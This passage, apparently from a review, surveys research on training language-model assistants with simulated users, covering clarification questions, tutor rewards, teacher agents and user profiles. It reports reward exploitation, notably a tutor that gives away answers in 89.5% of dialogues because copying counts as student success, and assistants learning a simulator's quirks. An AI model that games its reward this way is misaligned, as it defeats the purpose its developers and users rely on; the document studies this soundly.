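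Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, solve this problem by scoring each reply according to the conversations that follow from it. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the training program simulates the next few exchanges several times. The reply's score is the average, over these simulations, of

task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

The middle term penalises text the user has to read or write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Engagement is a judge's rating from 0 to 1. When Wu and colleagues looked two exchanges ahead in the word-splitting example, the question scored much higher than the code.

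They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on simulated coding conversations, then tested it on a different task in which some questions were ambiguous and others were clear:

| Model | Asks for clarification when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with CollabLLM training | 52.8% | 72.3% |

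Training made the model ask questions more often, by about 37 percentage points when they were needed and by 18 when they weren't. The model therefore learned something about when to ask, but it also became more likely to ask in general.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model with instructions to ask questions. They report that the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original. The model with instructions was the slowest of the three. One participant complained that it asked the same questions over and over, so the instructions apparently didn't teach it when to stop. One person using the trained model also had to repeat information they had already given.

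### Agreeing on shorter descriptions

Questions improve a single conversation, but partners who often discuss the same things can also save effort by agreeing on shorter names. Researchers study this with *repeated reference games*, in which a speaker repeatedly describes the same pictures for a listener to pick out. People might begin with "the figure that looks like someone skating with both arms out" and end with "the skater".

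*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains models that handle both images and text on simulated games between models. The trained models communicate more efficiently as a game goes on, without further changes to their weights. Training needs both pressures in the title because a speaker rewarded only for success has no reason to shorten a description that works, and one penalised only for length would do best to say nothing. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) instead trains models on examples from human conversations. These models got better at forming conventions in the reference game without having trained on it.

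These conventions are less brittle than the private codes of agents that train together. A short name like "the skater" comes from a longer description that the listener has already understood, so the pair can form it during their first conversation. The model has learned how to build conventions with a partner, whereas a Hanabi agent trained by self-play uses conventions that were fixed during training.

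### Rewarding tutors for what students can do

A tutor reverses the roles, because the AI now knows the answer and the student has to learn it. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, train a tutor based on a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed student, Llama 3.1 8B. They discuss a maths problem for up to 16 turns. The student then tries the problem several times, and the tutor's reward is

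proportion of correct attempts − λ · (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

The judges are language models that check whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. For each problem, the program runs eight dialogues and compares them using GRPO.

Suppose a tutor gives away the answer and the student always gets it right, while another gives only hints and the student succeeds half the time. With λ at 0, their rewards are 1 and 0.5, so training favours giving away the answer. With λ at 0.75, the first reward falls to 0.25 and hints become the better strategy. The results on 500 new problems followed this logic:

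| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Dialogues that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| No reward for correct attempts | 7.6 | 3.4% |

The last tutor, which learned only to satisfy the judges, rarely gave away an answer but helped the student less than the untrained model did. This is direct evidence that a tutor's reward should include how well the student does.

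The other end of the table shows how easily a tutor can exploit that reward. The student attempts the same problem with the dialogue still visible, so copying the answer counts as success. A new problem of the same kind would be a better test because the old answer would not help. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues agree that measuring real learning requires a delayed test of whether students can transfer what they learned. They also used only one simulated student and no human students. *PEARL* (2026) addresses the lack of variety with a simulated student whose knowledge, habits of thought and ability to learn can be set explicitly, so a designer can expose the tutor to many kinds of student.

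### Skilled agents can be poor teachers

Could a designer avoid rewarding the student's success by simply choosing the most capable model as the teacher? Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested four models that solve computing tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They collected 8,100 successful attempts from each model, all on the same tasks, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate them. These are the scores of the teachers and their students on a separate benchmark:

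| Teacher | Teacher's score | 8B student | 32B student | Teacher's actions that followed a relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |

Of the four teachers, the best performer had the weakest students and the worst performer had the strongest. Four teachers are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that skill alone is a poor predictor of how well a teacher teaches.

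Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to checks, such as reading a file before editing it. Claude finished in 3.8 turns on average and DeepSeek in 7.3, but length doesn't fully explain the difference, because students trained on DeepSeek's longest successful attempts did worse than those trained on its shortest ones for the same tasks. When the researchers stopped the 32B student from learning the turns with relevant checks, its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%, but it fell only to 19.1% when they left out the same number of random turns. A 32B student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek attempts scored 16.1%, slightly better than one trained on all of Claude's successes.

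Claude's attempts resemble the literal expert's demonstration in the office supplies example. An agent that already expects a file to contain certain text can edit it without reading it first, but a student that copies the edit doesn't learn to check what a file contains. A reward for finishing the task gives a skilled agent no reason to include steps that only a learner needs.

DeepSeek wasn't trying to teach either, and nobody rewarded any of the four for their students' scores, so the experiment doesn't show that the student's success has to be part of the reward. A designer could instead train a student on each teacher's attempts and keep the teacher whose student does best. But the designer has to use the student's success somehow, and the tutoring results suggest that rewarding it works, provided that the student can't succeed by copying. Rewarding the checks themselves would be riskier,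 because an agent could earn the reward by reading files for no purpose.

### Simulated users are too easy

All this training depends on how closely the simulated partner resembles a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that direct comparisons of simulated users and people were still scarce. One of the largest is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares 451 people with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks for a user through conversation. The simulators made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. The benchmark's automatic scores were unrelated to how people rated the quality of the help, so those scores would be a poor reward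 for training even with a perfect simulator.

Most simulators are assistants instructed to act like users. Developers have trained these models to be clear and cooperative, but real users often aren't. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) therefore introduces UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to write the user's side of a conversation, and finds that it behaves more like real users than prompted assistants do. The paper warns that overly cooperative simulators can make the assistants being tested look better than they are.

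Suh and colleagues measured what this does to training. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with four simulators and changed nothing else. Three of the simulators were role-players, meaning language models with instructions to act as a user, and the fourth had learned to imitate the human side of WildChat. The table shows how the resulting assistants did on a benchmark made from real requests, with a new simulator based on later human data, and with people. Judges' scores are out of 100, and a win rate of 50% means that people liked the trained and untrained assistants equally:

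| Simulator used in training | Benchmark requirements met | Judges' score with the new simulator | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 61.1 | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 74.7 | Not tested |
| Role-player with varied personalities | 57.7% | 76.8 | Not tested |
| Imitation of people | 61.5% | 82.8 | 58.1% |

The second-row assistant's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 when it worked with the simulator that trained it, but the 283 people in the study, who wrote documents with two assistants side by side, saw no improvement. Judging an assistant by its training simulator can therefore be as misleading as judging a Hanabi agent by self-play. The new simulator ranked the assistants in the same order as the benchmark did, but it exaggerated the improvement.

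The assistant trained with a simulated user that imitated people improved for real users. Its advantage over the assistant trained with a basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the benchmark, and was not significant in maths or coding. This makes sense if training with a realistic simulated user mainly teaches an assistant to follow what a user wants, because a maths problem has the same answer whoever asks.

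Using a larger model to role-play the user didn't produce a significantly better assistant. For the simulator that imitated people, an increase from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the proportion of requirements met from 61.5% to 64.8%. The larger imitator also predicted real users' messages better. Accuracy and usefulness increased together here, unlike in Milli and Dragan's study, where a more accurate user model didn't improve the robot's inferences.

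*StudentSim* (2026) reports a similar result in chess. Its tutor comments on a simulated student's move, the student revises it, and the tutor's reward depends on the quality of the new move. Human evaluators rated a tutor trained with a purpose-built simulated student higher for accuracy, guidance and personalisation than one trained with GPT-5.4 acting as the student. However, they were rating the tutors' comments, so the study doesn't show that either tutor improved anyone's chess.

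Three differences may explain why *CollabLLM* helped people even though it also used a role-player. Suh and colleagues followed its study design and used the same kinds of writing task, but *CollabLLM* started from a larger assistant, and its reward included task success measured against a reference answer. Its role-player was also instructed to imitate typical user behaviour, whereas Suh and colleagues tested only their most basic role-player with people. Role-players can evidently be good enough for some training, but a rising score with one of them is weak evidence that real users will benefit, because an assistant can learn the role-player's quirks, much as speakers learned to send nonsense to an overconfident listener.

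### Adding a profile of the user

The user models described so far are outside the assistant, but a designer can also have the assistant keep an explicit record of what it has learned about the current user. This record is usually a belief about that one user rather than a model of how users behave.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, have the assistant write out a profile of the user at every turn. A simulated user with a known profile reveals it gradually, and part of the assistant's reward is

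2 × (number of correct entries) / (entries written + entries in the true profile)

If the true profile has four entries and the assistant writes three, two of them correct, this part of its reward is 4/7, or about 0.57. Another part is for replies that suit the profile it has written. On a personalisation benchmark with simulated users, this assistant scored 73.4 out of 100. The same starting model scored 44.3 when trained to imitate good replies and 45.3 when trained on pairs of better and worse replies. But only the assistant with the profile learned through live conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the profile contributed.

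A cleaner comparison comes from Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They start with ordinary conversation-level training and add a bonus at each turn for learning about the user:

γ · φ(new belief) − φ(old belief)

Here φ measures how good the belief is, for example by the probability it assigns to the user's true type. If γ is 1 and a question raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the bonus is 0.3. Training therefore rewards a useful question immediately, instead of relying on a single reward at the end. In simulated teaching and fitness conversations, assistants trained with the bonus learned more about users and adapted to them better than those trained without it.

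Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that a bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best, only how easily training finds it. But in a conversation that ends after T turns, the bonuses add up to γ^T · φ(final belief) − φ(first belief), so the assistant can still gain by asking personal questions whose answers it never uses, unless the designer sets the final φ to zero. The experiment changes the reward, not how the assistant predicts users' behaviour, and all of its users were simulated.

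Other researchers have tested finished systems with the user model removed. The agent in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), which tries to motivate people, keeps a belief about the user's state and predicts how that state will change. Removing either component made its conversations less effective. *Simulating Before Planning* (2025) reports a similar loss from removing its user profiles, with a larger effect in persuasion than in emotional support. These results may not carry over to assistance games, which are cooperative, unlike persuasion. Removing a component can also hurt performance simply because the rest of the system was built to use its output.

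### Copying a teacher that can read minds

In *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simulator generates a user with changing beliefs, goals and moods. A teacher model that can see all of these writes the ideal reply. The assistant, which sees only the conversation, learns to imitate the teacher.

This training improved three small models on every personalisation measure, including gains of 27 to 41 percentage points in writing replies that respected a user's preferences. Two of the models also improved on all three tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but the third got worse on two of them, by 8.2 and 7.0 points. Because the trained models were compared with the original models, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the teacher's special knowledge and how much from extra training.

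A teacher that already knows what the user wants also has no need to ask. Suppose 60% of users want a red object, 40% want a blue one, and nothing in the conversation shows which. The teacher always fetches the right object, so an assistant that copies it perfectly will fetch red 60% of the time and blue 40%. It will succeed in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases. Always fetching red would succeed in 60%, and asking could succeed every time. Training on the outcome of a conversation avoids this problem because it rewards the assistant for what works given what it can see. Wang and colleagues suggest future work on methods for actively finding out what users want.

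### A user model inside the assistant

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a language model both a belief about the user and a model of how she behaves, and use them to plan while it is helping. Their assistant, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
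2. For each possible question, the assistant simulates answers from users with these different intentions and estimates how much better it could then act.
3. It asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the burden on the user.

Suppose the user means one thing with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a correct action scores 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. Acting immediately on the likelier meaning scores 0.6 on average, while asking first scores 0.9, so the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a mistake, and a correction also subtracts 0.1, acting first scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96 on average, so the assistant shouldn't ask. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification in total when users could correct it.

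In simulated cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method of planning with a user model satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It needed no training, but its prompt included profiles of other users. Without these profiles, it satisfied 49% to 52% of preferences, still more than the fine-tuned model. However, the fine-tuned model was trained to imitate a model that knew the user's preferences, and it had not learned to limit its questions. The result therefore doesn't show that planning with a user model is better than training on conversation-level reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

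None of these studies trains two language models with the same conversation-level reward, gives only one a replaceable model of user behaviour, and tests both with people. Existing materials would allow this comparison, because a simulator like the one Suh and colleagues trained on human messages could serve either as the assistant's training partner or as the user model that REVOIR uses before it replies. Using the same simulator in both roles would keep the assumptions about users constant and show whether having a user model inside the assistant helps.
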